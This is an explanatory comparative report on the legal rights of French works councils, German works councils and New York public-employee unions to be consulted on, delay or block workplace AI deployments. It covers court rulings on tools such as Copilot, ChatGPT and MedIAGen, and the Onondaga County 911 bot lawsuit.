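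In February 2026 the Paris court applied the distinction in an employer's favor. A company had offered employees Copilot 365 for four months on a voluntary basis. The council appointed an expert, the company objected, and the judge cancelled the appointment. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* explains that the judge gave two reasons, either of which would have been enough. The company had not yet decided on a real deployment, and the assistant had little effect on working conditions because it was not meant for particular tasks or jobs. The judge treated the council's fears of job losses and more intense work as hypothetical, and added that higher productivity is not in itself a health risk.

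Judges can't see what managers intend, so they rely on outward signs such as how many people use the tool, for how long, and whether they may refuse. An employer can plan around these signs by keeping a trial short, small and voluntary, but it can't do so indefinitely. Even CMS, which approves of the Copilot ruling, accepts that a council could demand consultation if an experiment went on until the outcome was already decided.

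### What counts as new technology

The Créteil case concerned Infopro Digital, which publishes trade magazines such as *L'Usine nouvelle* for manufacturers and *Le Moniteur* for the construction industry. Two of its subsidiaries, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur, had given staff AI tools that polished the style of articles, transcribed recordings, summarized texts and drafted articles from the transcripts. In *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, a statement published by the journalists' union SNJ, staff representatives recall that management denied that generative AI was a new technology or that it could affect jobs or the organization of work.

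The judge found it beyond serious dispute that AI is a new technology whose deployment in the press is likely to affect employees' working conditions. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* describes this as the first ruling to expressly classify AI tools as new technology under article L. 2312-8. The judge suspended the tools but let Infopro's internal working groups continue studying AI. Each council also received €5,000 in damages.

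The Paris Court of Appeal judgment of May 2026 almost certainly decided the appeal in this case. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a law firm's summary, does not name the company or the lower court. But it describes a specialist media company with an IT policy on tools such as ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant that transcribed recordings, corrected text and suggested headlines. Infopro had both, and appeals from Créteil go to Paris.

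The appeal judges read "new technologies" broadly, to include any technology that is new to the company, even when the rest of the industry already uses it. It made no difference that some employees had tried AI tools on their own initiative. The judges also considered that the assistant was on the company intranet and was likely to change working conditions and the kind and amount of work that employees received. The ruling carries more weight than the earlier orders, which came from courts of first instance. But it doesn't bind other appeal courts, including the Versailles court, which covers Nanterre, where many large companies have their headquarters.

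In a lawsuit over two tools at the public broadcaster France Télévisions, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris reached opposite results for each (*Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025*, 2025). The tools were Raiponse, a chatbot that had answered employees' human resources questions since 2022, and MedIAGen, a secure platform on which staff could use generative AI tools and build their own assistants.

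The judge, Sandra Mitterrand, compared the current Labor Code with the text in force until 2018. The old text required consultation on any "important" project to introduce new technology that was likely to affect employment, qualifications, pay, training or working conditions. The current one refers only to the introduction of new technologies. She concluded that the technology need not be important or affect any particular aspect of work, so long as it is likely to affect employees' situation in some way.

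Raiponse did not meet even this lenient test. Replacing its older language software with a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, was a considerable technical change, but the tool still answered the same kind of question. The council worried that wrong answers might lead employees to give up rights. The judge replied that this risk already existed, because the old version had given right answers only about 85 percent of the time. The council had also given an opinion on the first version in 2022, so the judge saw no need for a second consultation.

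France Télévisions had never consulted its works council about MedIAGen, although about 800 people had used the platform since the second quarter of 2024 and the company now planned to offer it to everyone. The company argued that MedIAGen only gave employees safer access to tools they were already using, and that its use was optional. The judge relied on the company's own presentations, in which it promised greater efficiency and described assistants that would automate everyday tasks. She gave the company 15 days to open a consultation and suspended the rollout until the council had given its views.

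At CS Group France, an IT company, two business units used WHOZ, a program in which employees recorded their skills and produced CVs. The license was due to expire in November 2025, and management chose two replacements, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. It argued that WHOZ already used AI and that the new programs continued the same functions. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the judge, Virginie Polo, largely agreed on those points but still ordered a consultation.

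The minutes of a September 2025 meeting persuaded the judge. Management had said that adoption would be "inevitable" and that the data would feed into annual reviews, project assignments and training plans. WHOZ had played no part in individual reviews, and its replacements would cover all employees instead of two units. The penalties she set were modest for a company with 2,241 employees, at most €45,000 each for failing to open the consultation and failing to suspend the rollout. CS Group had already voluntarily paused the rollout while it waited for the ruling.

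### Effects matter more than novelty

The chatbot and the skills programs make it fairly clear that the duty to consult depends on how a tool affects employees rather than on how much the technology changes. France Télévisions did not have to consult, although it changed the technology a good deal, because the work hardly changed. CS Group had to consult over a very small technical change because it gave managers new information about everyone. A private French hospital with 50 employees would almost certainly have to consult its council on an AI triage tool, because the tool would change how nurses decide whom to treat first.

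The test is harder to apply to general-purpose assistants, which have no fixed task. Copilot 365 and MedIAGen were both optional, and neither employer could say exactly how people would use them. But MedIAGen had been running for more than a year and was about to reach the whole company, while Copilot was in a four-month trial. The Copilot council also relied on a different ground, an important change to working conditions, which is harder to show than the introduction of new technology. CMS doubts that arguing new technology would have changed the outcome, since the judge found no definite effect on work, but the point remains open.

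Some employers' lawyers think judges are stretching the statute. Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who oversees employment law commentary at the firm CMS, argues this in *Intelligence artificielle : le forçage de la consultation du CSE*. He agrees with the ruling on Raiponse but not with the one on MedIAGen. Before 2018, he explains, a works council handled employment and pay while a separate committee handled health and safety, so the code had to list effects to divide the work between them. A 2017 reform merged the two bodies and dropped the list. In his reading, the new council can consider any effect, but someone still has to identify one. The MedIAGen judge acknowledged that the platform's impact was not precisely known, so in his view she ordered a consultation based only on suspicion.

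Loiseau asks councils for objective evidence of a foreseeable risk, not proof that harm has occurred. He wants the evidence before the expert starts work, because otherwise the expert's report would be used to justify the consultation under which it was commissioned.

The best argument against making a works council show specific effects before it is consulted is that the French Labour Code requires consultation before the decision, when nobody has measured much. The employer has most of the evidence, and the council gets the documents and an expert's help only once the consultation opens. The council would therefore need the information that the consultation is supposed to provide. An unnecessary consultation usually takes a month or two, and management remains free to decide afterwards.

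That reply is more convincing for new tools than for MedIAGen. Hundreds of people had used the platform for a year, and a commission on new technologies had discussed it in September 2024, so the council could reasonably have gathered some examples of what it changed. Loiseau also points out that a late suspension makes sense only if the company can still take account of the opinion. It usually can with software, unlike with a completed office move, but switching off a tool that people rely on is more disruptive than delaying its launch.

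CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* makes a narrower complaint about CS Group, observing that after this ruling a council can apparently be consulted on new technology even when no new technology is involved. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but the judge could have reached the same result more easily. The same item in article L. 2312-8 also covers important changes to working conditions, and extending a skills database from two units to the whole company and using it in annual reviews seems to be such a change.

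### What happens after a negative opinion

An employer that receives a negative opinion must explain what it has done in response, and may then go ahead. Infopro did both. This account comes from its staff representatives, in *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), published by the journalists' union SNJ-CGT. They had understood the July ruling to cover every generative AI tool, but at the end of August the company disabled only ChatGPT and its in-house assistant, Digi. The consultation opened a month later. Both councils hired the same firm of experts, which found that staff had too little information and no training, and that management had no clear idea how AI would affect staff jobs.

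Both councils gave negative opinions. They asked for a charter on the use of AI and for regular consultations as the project developed. Management refused both requests and promised only a training plan. By December 9, 2025, it had told staff that the two tools were available again, a little over three months after blocking them. If the 2026 appeal was Infopro's, it came too late to affect this consultation, but it strengthened the position of other councils.

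On May 4, 2026, Infopro announced that it would cut all 19 permanent copy editor posts at the two subsidiaries, according to SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge* (2026). Five new editors working with AI would cover 26 titles. The company justified the cuts by citing "technological change", which French law accepts as an economic ground for dismissal. The representatives pointed out that the company had denied for months that AI was a new technology.

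The councils had not been able to prevent the job cuts through the consultation on the AI tools. But under article L. 2312-8, any measure that affects the size of the workforce is a separate subject, so management had to consult them again. On September 15, 2026, a judge in interim proceedings suspended the elimination of eight posts at Gisi, according to Boursorama's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA* (2026). The company could still use its AI tools while the job cuts were suspended.

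Unions can now use the threat of such orders to bargain before anyone goes to court. On September 30, 2026, the managers' union at RATP, the Paris public transport operator, started an internal dispute procedure over what it called a failure to consult elected representatives on AI. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports that management had five working days to meet the union and record the outcome in writing. Workplace elections at RATP were due three weeks later, which may partly explain the timing.

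### The European minimum

The French right goes beyond what European Union law requires. Directive 2002/14/EC requires member states to provide for informing and consulting employees on decisions likely to substantially change how a company organizes work. Each state chooses whether the rules apply to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. States also choose the sanctions, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, so the directive doesn't guarantee that a judge in another country could pause a rollout. The Paris judge in the France Télévisions case cited the directive when she called suspension an appropriate remedy, but she was applying French procedure.

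Article 26(7) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed it to December 2, 2027. High-risk systems include those used to hire, promote or dismiss people or to monitor their performance. The skills programs at CS Group might well qualify if managers used them to evaluate staff, but the Infopro journalists' assistant for correcting articles would not. The Act leaves stronger national consultation rights in place.

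The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. It extends consultation to the introduction of automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them, and to substantial changes in how a platform uses those systems. Loiseau suggests that French judges could borrow the "substantial changes" standard for software updates, and it would fit the Raiponse ruling well. Under the directive, individual workers can also demand an explanation and human review of certain automated decisions.

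Data protection law also gives individual employees the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains that since a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, a decision can count as automated even if a person nominally approves it. An employee can invoke this right against a dismissal or promotion decision that an algorithm effectively made. The right is little help to a copy editor whose employer uses AI to edit articles, and it does not let employees as a group refuse a system. German works councils can sometimes refuse one, because German law requires their agreement for some technology.

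## German works councils: the Hamburg ChatGPT case

French employers only have to consult the works council, but German employers need its agreement for some decisions. If they can't get it, a conciliation board decides. On January 16, 2024, in case 24 BVGa 1/24, the Hamburg Labor Court became the first German court to rule on whether this requirement applies to ChatGPT. The council lost, largely because of how employees accessed the tool.

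### ChatGPT through private accounts

The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, put guidelines and a manual on its intranet and encouraged employees to use generative AI in their work, but did not require them to. Those who wanted to use ChatGPT opened it in a web browser, created a private account and paid any costs themselves. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report that the company did not know which employees had accounts, when they used them or what they typed.

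The group works council, which represents employees across several companies under common control, objected by email on December 18, 2023, and told the employer to block ChatGPT and similar programs and take the documents off the intranet. It wanted a ban on AI tools until the two sides had concluded a works agreement, a written contract that binds the employer and protects every employee it covers. It then applied for an interim injunction, and the court ruled on January 16, 2024.

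The council relied on section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the statute on works councils in private companies. Employees can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, though many small workplaces never do. On most subjects the employer only has to inform or consult the council. Section 87(1) lists fourteen matters that require the council's agreement, a right known as codetermination (Federal Ministry of Justice, *Works Constitution Act*, English translation). They include working hours, methods of pay and mobile work, but not new tools as such or job cuts. The council therefore had to argue that ChatGPT fell under one of the listed matters, and it tried three.

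### Why the court rejected each claim

Number 1 on the list covers the rules of the workplace and employees' conduct. German courts apply it to rules on how people behave at work, such as a smoking ban, but not to instructions on how to do the job. Loschelder's *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, explains that the court saw ChatGPT as a new work tool that the employer allowed on certain conditions, so the guidelines concerned the work itself. Employees apparently had to disclose when they had used AI. The court's reading is the more natural one for this rule too, because the disclosure concerned the product of their work, although one could also call it a rule about honesty.

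Number 6 covers "technical devices designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Federal Labor Court, Germany's highest labor court, reads this broadly. A device counts if it is objectively suitable for monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. The council's claim failed even on this reading because the employer could not see into private accounts. ChatGPT's provider could, but the court reasoned that any pressure from being watched came from the provider, not the employer. The duty to disclose AI use gave managers some information about who used it, but Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* explains that this did not count because the information came from the employees, not the technology.

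The council's best argument was probably that the browser recorded usage data, which might have shown who had visited ChatGPT. According to SKW Schwarz's *Co-determination rights of the works council when using ChatGPT* (2024), the court replied that this recording was a feature of the browser, not of ChatGPT. A group works agreement already covered the browser, so the council had already exercised its co-determination rights over that monitoring.

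Number 7 covers health protection. The council argued that AI could cause mental stress, but the court rejected this because the council had not identified any specific risk. A better-prepared claim could still succeed. German employers must assess workplace risks, including mental stress, so a council could first press for an assessment that covers AI and then use the results to support its claim.

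The ruling gives employers an odd incentive to leave staff to open private accounts. This avoids the negotiation with the works council that company accounts normally require. But confidential information is then harder to protect, which matters a good deal to a maker of medical devices, whereas an employer that pays for company accounts can usually control how long the provider keeps the data. This is mostly a criticism of the statute, because number 6 protects employees from surveillance by their employer, and there was none in this case.

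### The same tool on company accounts

Suppose the manufacturer now buys 400 company accounts for the same chatbot, and using it is still optional. An administrator can see in a log that a woman in the complaints department sent 60 prompts on Monday, none on Tuesday and one at 11 p.m. on Wednesday, but the company promises never to look at the log.

The council would now almost certainly have a right of codetermination. According to Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024), the right depends on whether the employer can see who uses the tool, when and how often. The promise does not affect this right, because the log makes monitoring possible, but the promise could become a term of the works agreement. If the company launches the accounts without the council's agreement, the council can seek an interim injunction against their use, as KPMG Law's *Erfolgreiches Change Management in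 der HR Abteilung* (2025) warns employers.

Most AI tools that employers supply resemble this second version. Microsoft's Copilot usually comes as part of Office 365, which employers can use to monitor users, and Fingerle and Schubert point to a 2022 Federal Labor Court decision that treated Office 365 as subject to codetermination. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of Copilot's automatic meeting minutes, which show who said what. Even Südwesttextil, an employers' association, tells its members in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that AI systems regularly need the council's agreement, and treats Hamburg as an exception.

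The two versions differ only in the log. The chatbot's errors and its threat to jobs are the same in both, so the council's strongest right depends on something that may have little to do with its objection. A private German hospital would need its council's agreement to an AI triage tool that recorded which nurse had overridden a ranking. If the tool recorded nothing about the nurses, the council could not use number 6, even if the tool often ranked patients wrongly. In practice a hospital would want such records, partly to check whether the tool works.

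### The conciliation board

If the employer and the council can't agree on a matter listed in section 87, either side can take it to a conciliation board (*Einigungsstelle*). Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an independent chair, often a labor court judge. If they can't agree on the chair or the number of members, the labor court decides. Grambow (2025) explains that even if the employer objects that the council has no right of codetermination, the court will set up the board unless the board plainly lacks jurisdiction.

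The board's members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too, so in effect the chair usually decides or persuades one side to change its position. The board must weigh the interests of the business against those of the employees. Its award replaces the missing agreement. The employer pays for the proceedings, including the fees of the chair and any outside members, which gives it a financial reason to settle.

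In the chatbot example, the council might demand that the company delete the logs after 30 days and never use them in appraisals. The company wants to keep them for a year to investigate security breaches. The chair proposes 90 days, with access only for the security team and no use in appraisals. The company's members vote for this and the council's members vote against it, and the company may launch the tool on those terms.

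The council has therefore delayed the chatbot and attached conditions rather than blocked it, so calling codetermination a veto is slightly misleading. But the delay has no fixed end. Politico had to wait only 60 days, while a German employer has to wait for the board, which makes employers more willing to compromise. Delay is the council's only way to apply pressure, because the Act forbids it to call a strike.

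Either side can challenge an award in the labor court. A side that argues the board exceeded its discretion must do so within two weeks, but the litigation can last much longer. In *1 ABR 23/25*, the award dated from April 2023. Two years later, a Hamburg appeal court barred the employer from carrying it out, and the Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) then lifted that bar.

Unless the parties agree otherwise, either can end a works agreement with three months' notice. But on matters that a board can decide, its terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. If the company cancelled the agreement, the rule on appraisals would stay in force, and the council could still go to a board about a replacement. This protection is more lasting than what the Politico journalists have.

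### The AI provisions of 2021

The Works Council Modernization Act added three provisions on AI to the Works Constitution Act. They took effect on June 18, 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of Works Council Modernization Act including requirements for AI use*. None gives the council a general say over whether the employer uses AI.

Section 90 already required employers to inform the council in good time about planned working procedures, and it now expressly includes the use of AI. The employer must also discuss the effects on employees early enough to take the council's suggestions into account. The Hamburg court mentioned this right in passing, though the council had not based its case on it, and added that section 90 does not entitle a council to a works agreement or to block the employer's decision. The section resembles the French duty to consult but is harder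 to enforce. German courts have been reluctant to halt a project over a breach, and the Act's penalty for failing to inform the council is a fine of at most €10,000.

Under Section 80(3), a council that wants an expert at the employer's expense normally has to show that it needs the help, but the Act treats the need as given when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Employer and council must still agree on who the expert is, what the job covers and how much it costs. If they can't agree, the council has to go to the labor court.

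Section 95 requires the council's approval for guidelines on choosing whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss. If the council and employer disagree, the conciliation board decides. The new paragraph 2a applies the same rules when the employer uses AI to draw up the guidelines. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), the section covers a tool that filters staff for redundancy but typically not an assistant like Copilot. The section less clearly covers a tool that ranks applicants by patterns in past hiring, because nobody has drawn up guidelines. A council would argue that the patterns work as guidelines, and that seems right, since otherwise an employer could avoid the rule by leaving the criteria to the software.

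The council's rights over an AI tool vary considerably in strength:

| Provision | When it applies | What the council gets | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 90 | The employer plans to use AI in working procedures | Information and consultation | The employer decides |
| Section 80(3) | The council has to assess AI | An expert, without having to prove the need | The labor court settles the terms |
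| Section 87(1) no. 6 | The tool can monitor employees | Codetermination | The conciliation board decides |
| Section 95(2a) | The employer uses AI to draw up selection guidelines | Codetermination | The conciliation board decides |
| Sections 111 and 112 | A major change threatens substantial disadvantages for staff, in a company with more than 20 employees | Consultation and a compensation plan | The board can usually impose compensation but can't stop the change |

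### Later rulings

Few later rulings deal directly with AI, and CMS notes that Germany's highest courts have not yet decided many of the open questions. Albrecht (2026) reports the most important of these rulings in *Klare Grenzen für die Schlichtung bei KI- und Digitalisierungs-Umbau im Betrieb*. The regional labor court in Cologne, an appeal court, held that a conciliation board for a restructuring prompted by AI cannot also decide on the introduction and use of the AI systems if either side objects.

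This follows from the last row of the table. When a company makes a major change, such as introducing entirely new work methods, it must negotiate with the council over the change itself, including whether and when to make it, and over a compensation plan for the employees who lose out. A board can usually impose the compensation plan, but it can only mediate on the change itself. If the board could also impose terms on the AI systems, a council would gain power over the restructuring that the Act does not give it. A council worried about monitoring can still use section 87, but it presumably needs a separate board for that. An employer also needs the council's consent to settle everything at once.

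Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2026) describes a Federal Labor Court decision of September 22, 2025, in a dispute between a municipal hospital operator and its council over how to enforce an order under section 87. The court held that judges must determine what the employer may not do by interpreting the order itself. The ruling is not specific to AI, but it matters to any council that wins an injunction. An order that names one chatbot may not cover the product that replaces it six months later, so councils would do well to describe the functions they object to.

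### What works agreements contain

Councils and employers settle most questions about AI by agreement. For example, the truck maker MAN, part of the Volkswagen group, has a group-wide agreement on AI. In June 2026 the Bavarian branch of the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) gave MAN's works council an award for it. According to Ad Hoc News, the agreement's central principle is that AI should relieve employees, not make them redundant.

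The council could not have forced this principle on the company. Under section 87(1) no. 6, a conciliation board can set terms on monitoring but cannot protect jobs. A council that wants job protection has to persuade the employer, and it can use its agreement on monitoring as a bargaining chip. How much the principle protects employees depends on its wording. A statement of purpose would probably not make a dismissal invalid, but a clause ruling out dismissals because of AI could, since works agreements apply directly to each employee.

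The detailed terms tend to be more routine. *Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model agreement from the Bavarian employers' association vbw, covers all employees except executives and uses the EU AI Act's definition of AI. It provides for training during working hours, which works council members may attend. *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), a model agreement from the Bochum research center HUMAINE, notes that only a fraction of companies have any rules on AI. AI use has grown faster than the rules. *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), from the industry association Bitkom, puts the share of companies using AI at 36 percent in 2025, nearly double the earlier figure.

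The DGB considers the present law too weak. Its *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (February 2026) calls for new and clear rules on AI, including on codetermination. In December the unions and the employers' confederation BDA agreed on a joint paper about AI's opportunities for the economy, but not on the role of codetermination, as the title of *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) indicates. The existing right depends on surveillance, and unions want one that also covers job quality and job losses. Employers already need the council's agreement for most AI tools and don't want to negotiate over the purpose of each one as well.

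### Employee seats on supervisory boards

German employees also help elect the supervisory boards of large companies. The supervisory board appoints and oversees the management board, which runs the business. Under the Codetermination Act of 1976, employees elect half the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees. Under a separate law, they generally elect a third in companies with between 500 and 2,000.

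Employees hold half the seats on the board but have less than half the power. If the board can't elect a chair by a two-thirds majority, the shareholders' representatives choose one. When a vote is tied, the board votes again, and if that vote is also tied, the chair has two votes. On a board of 20, the shareholders' side can therefore win 11 to 10 if it stays united. The employee side may be divided. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Act Concerning Co-determination of Employees*, a partial translation of the 1976 Act, treats executive staff as a separate group from other employees. One of the employee seats goes to executive staff, whom works councils do not represent.

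The supervisory board cannot manage the company, so it has no general power over which software the company buys. But German company law requires either the company's articles or the board itself to list types of transaction that need the board's consent. These typically include acquisitions, large investments and plant closures, often above a certain sum. If the threshold were €25 million, the board would vote on a €40 million automated customer service platform but not on a €300,000 chatbot subscription. Employee representatives could propose adding AI systems that affect many jobs to the list, but they would need at least one shareholder representative to vote with them or be absent. Even if the board refused consent, management could ask the shareholders' meeting to override it by a three-quarters majority.

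Employee seats on the supervisory board carry more power at Volkswagen, where a special statute requires a two-thirds majority to build or relocate a plant, so the employee half can block such a decision. No comparable statute covers AI.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether employee representatives have ever held up an AI deployment in this way, because supervisory board members must keep deliberations confidential. The chair's casting vote and the usual consent lists make a formal refusal unlikely. Employee members can still ask questions early, when plans are easier to change, and managers may prefer to amend a project rather than use the casting vote to force it through. But employee members can't freely pass confidential plans to the works council, even though the council may share company secrets with them.

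Neither the Works Constitution Act nor the 1976 Act covers public authorities. German public employees elect staff councils under separate laws, and Zöllner (2024) asks in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* whether those councils have weaker rights over AI. In New York, a dispute over AI at a public emergency call center went to court.

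## New York public employees: the lawsuit over AI answering calls at a 911 center

In October 2026, news outlets reported that the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), a union of public employees in New York State, had sued Onondaga County over AI software that answers some non-emergency calls at the county's 911 center. The CSEA could challenge the deployment itself because a New York statute forbids public employers from transferring their employees' existing work to AI, whereas a German works council would have had to argue that the software could monitor staff.

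### What the software does

Onondaga County, which includes Syracuse, buys the software from Prepared, a company that the police technology firm Axon recently acquired. The county budgeted $350,000 for it in 2026, according to the local news site Central Current. Part of the software transcribes and summarizes emergency calls while a human call taker handles them, and another part is a bot that talks to callers by itself. The bot answers calls to the center's ordinary ten-digit numbers and also receives other calls that turn out not to be emergencies. If a caller mentions certain emergency words or situations, the bot is meant to hand the call back to a person.

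The county says the center is badly short of staff and hopes the software will limit burnout. Other centers have shifted a lot of routine work to AI. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant processes up to 40 percent of calls to the administrative lines, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025). A system in Lake County, Indiana, handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. The main danger is a missed emergency, a concern Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America raised with Central Current. For example, a caller who says only that her husband is talking strangely may be describing a stroke without using any obvious emergency word.

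### The claim and the likely defense

The union argues that state law prohibits transferring government employees' work to AI software, according to Police1's *N.Y. dispatcher union sues, alleging AI tool that answers some non-emergency calls* (2026). It wants the county to stop using the software to answer certain non-emergency calls (Moss, *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*, 2026). As described, that request would let the county keep transcribing emergency calls even if the union won. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

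The county's earlier statements suggest how it might defend itself. Minutes published by the Onondaga County Legislature (2025) record officials assuring a committee that the software "Does not replace the job of the call taker". That is plausible for the transcription and translation they were describing, but much less so for a bot that answers the phone. The county could still argue that nobody has lost a job, since it can't fill its existing posts.

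### What the statute forbids

The statute is the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act. Its main rule for county employees is section 80(10) of the Civil Service Law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law, the education law* (2026) put that section into its present form. An employer's use of AI must not result in the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of employees, including a cut in their wages, benefits or non-overtime hours. It also must not result in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to an AI system.

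Suppose a center gets 1,000 non-emergency calls a day, each lasting four minutes, and a bot takes 400 of them. That is 1,600 minutes of work, or more than three eight-hour shifts. If the center has ten vacancies, it doesn't have to dismiss anyone or cut anyone's regular hours, so the first prohibition doesn't apply. The second does, because call takers used to answer those 400 calls. So the staffing shortage is a weak legal defense, even though it is a good reason to buy the software.

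The ban covers only an "artificial intelligence system" as the State Technology Law defines it. According to *New York’s LOADinG Act*, a critical brief from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, the system must make a prediction, recommendation or decision that "directly impacts the public", and the definition excludes basic automation. It would not cover a recorded menu that tells callers to press 2 for animal control, but it almost certainly covers a bot that listens to a caller and decides whether she needs a person.

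The legal position is less clear for other parts of Onondaga's software. The county planned to use the software to check call takers' work in real time, which a staff member had been doing by hand. Checking that work is an existing duty, but a tool that checks employees may not directly affect the public. The county gets its interpreters from an outside service, so live translation software that replaced them would not take over county employees' duties.

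The ban applies to state agencies and public authorities, counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts and various special districts. Parallel provisions in the Education Law cover the public universities and community colleges. A nurse at a state university hospital could invoke the ban against an AI triage tool that took over ranking patients, but a nurse at a private hospital could not. All of these provisions expire on July 1, 2028, unless the legislature renews them.

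### Four laws in fourteen months

The LOADinG Act began in June 2023 as a bill about how state agencies use AI, with nothing in it about jobs. The Manhattan Institute found that its sponsor added the employment provisions on June 3, 2024, three days before both houses passed it. The legislature then rewrote it three times:

| Signed | Law | Impact assessments and human review | Job protections |
|---|---|---|---|
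| December 2024 | Chapter 674 of 2024 | Required of state agencies | State employees, for existing and future duties |
| February 2025 | Chapter 96 of 2025 | Repealed | State employees, for existing duties only |
| December 2025 | Chapter 711 of 2025 | Restored, for every level of government | School and public university employees added |
| February 2026 | Chapter 86 of 2026 | Repealed again | Employees of counties, cities, towns and villages added |

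Both repeals were "chapter amendments", which New York uses unusually often. The governor agrees to sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes a second bill changing it, and the negotiations leave little public record. Both times, the assessment and review requirements had a delayed start, and the legislature repealed them before any agency had to comply.

The December 2025 version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law, the education law* (2025), would have required any government body, including a county, to test an automated decision-making tool for accuracy, bias and risks to public safety. The body would have had to publish the results, send them to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before using the tool, and stop using a tool that produced biased outcomes. A trained person with authority to change the tool's decisions would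 have had to oversee it. These rules would have taken effect on December 19, 2026. Without them, the LOADinG Act does not require Onondaga County to find out how often its bot misses an emergency.

The legislature also narrowed the job protections in some respects. In 2025 it dropped the ban on transferring future duties. In 2026 it removed "automated decision-making tools", a broad category that included software that only supports human decisions, so the remaining ban covers only AI systems.

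The Act also gives employees a veto over some deployments but no right to advance notice of them. Local employers must disclose only the tools they use for employment decisions such as hiring, and only "to the extent feasible", so they need not disclose a bot that answers the public's calls. Onondaga officials discussed theirs at public committee meetings, but another county could disclose much less. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil service law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require public employers to give unions 12 months' notice before they start to buy or deploy AI that changes or eliminates jobs, and then to bargain over the purchase itself.

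### Who can enforce the ban, and where

Section 80(10) does not specify who may enforce it. The Manhattan Institute expects most challenges to go to the Public Employment Relations Board (PERB), the state agency that decides public-sector labor disputes. But PERB mainly enforces the Taylor Law, New York's statute on public-sector bargaining, which does not include section 80(10). The union could complain to PERB that the county had changed its members' work without negotiating. That would be a claim about bargaining, and the usual remedy would be to restore the old arrangement and negotiate.

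In court, a judge can rule on the ban itself. New York courts can review whether a public body has broken the law, usually in an Article 78 proceeding. The person suing must have suffered an injury of the kind the statute was meant to prevent. Call takers whose work goes to a bot clearly qualify, so one of them could probably sue alone, which a Politico journalist could not do under the PEN Guild's contract. A union can also sue on behalf of members who could have sued themselves.

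The county may answer that the union should have gone to PERB, or that it sued too late, because the usual deadline for an Article 78 proceeding is four months from the final decision. The county chose Prepared in 2025, before the law protected county employees. The union has a good reply, since the ban covers the use of AI rather than its purchase, and the county uses the bot every day. The union is also helped by the effective date of the amendment covering counties. The governor signed it on February 13, 2026, but it took effect retroactively from December 19, 2025, the same day as the previous act. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence*, a flyer for members, gives the December date.

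A 911 caller would almost certainly lack standing to sue under section 80(10). The section protects jobs, and her interest is in reaching someone who understands that she needs an ambulance. A judge would probably hold that the legislature did not intend the section to protect callers, even if the bot had already misunderstood her.

She might have a claim for damages after an injury, though an award would not stop the county from using the bot. New York counties are not generally liable for failing to protect a particular person, but they can be if they promised her help and she relied on the promise. In *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman called 911 about a burglar and was told help would come right away. The operator had recorded the wrong address, and the burglar killed her. New York's highest court upheld an award of $800,000. If a bot made the same promise, the county might argue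 that software cannot make promises on its behalf. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada about its chatbot in 2024, and a New York judge would have good reason to do the same.

### Does the law block useful automation?

The Manhattan Institute objects mainly to the ban on transferring duties. AI can help a government mostly by taking over routine work such as intake and drafting, and the ban applies even if no employee loses pay. An agency can't even automate the work of staff who retire, because the law protects the duties as well as the employees. The brief also argues that agencies will avoid AI uses that might violate the statute, since it leaves terms like "displacement" undefined and a wrong guess can lead to a lawsuit. Taxpayers and service users each lose only a little, so few of them have a reason to organize against the statute.

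The brief's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. It cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of more than 5,000 customer support agents by 14 percent on average, and a British trial in which civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. In both, people kept doing the work with help from AI. The LOADinG Act may well allow that, as the brief partly concedes in saying that a drafting assistant might fall outside the definition. The law also hasn't deterred every agency. Oneida County (2026), also in central New York, announced that its Prepared system for non-emergency calls had gone live on March 10, less than four weeks after the governor signed the amendment covering counties.

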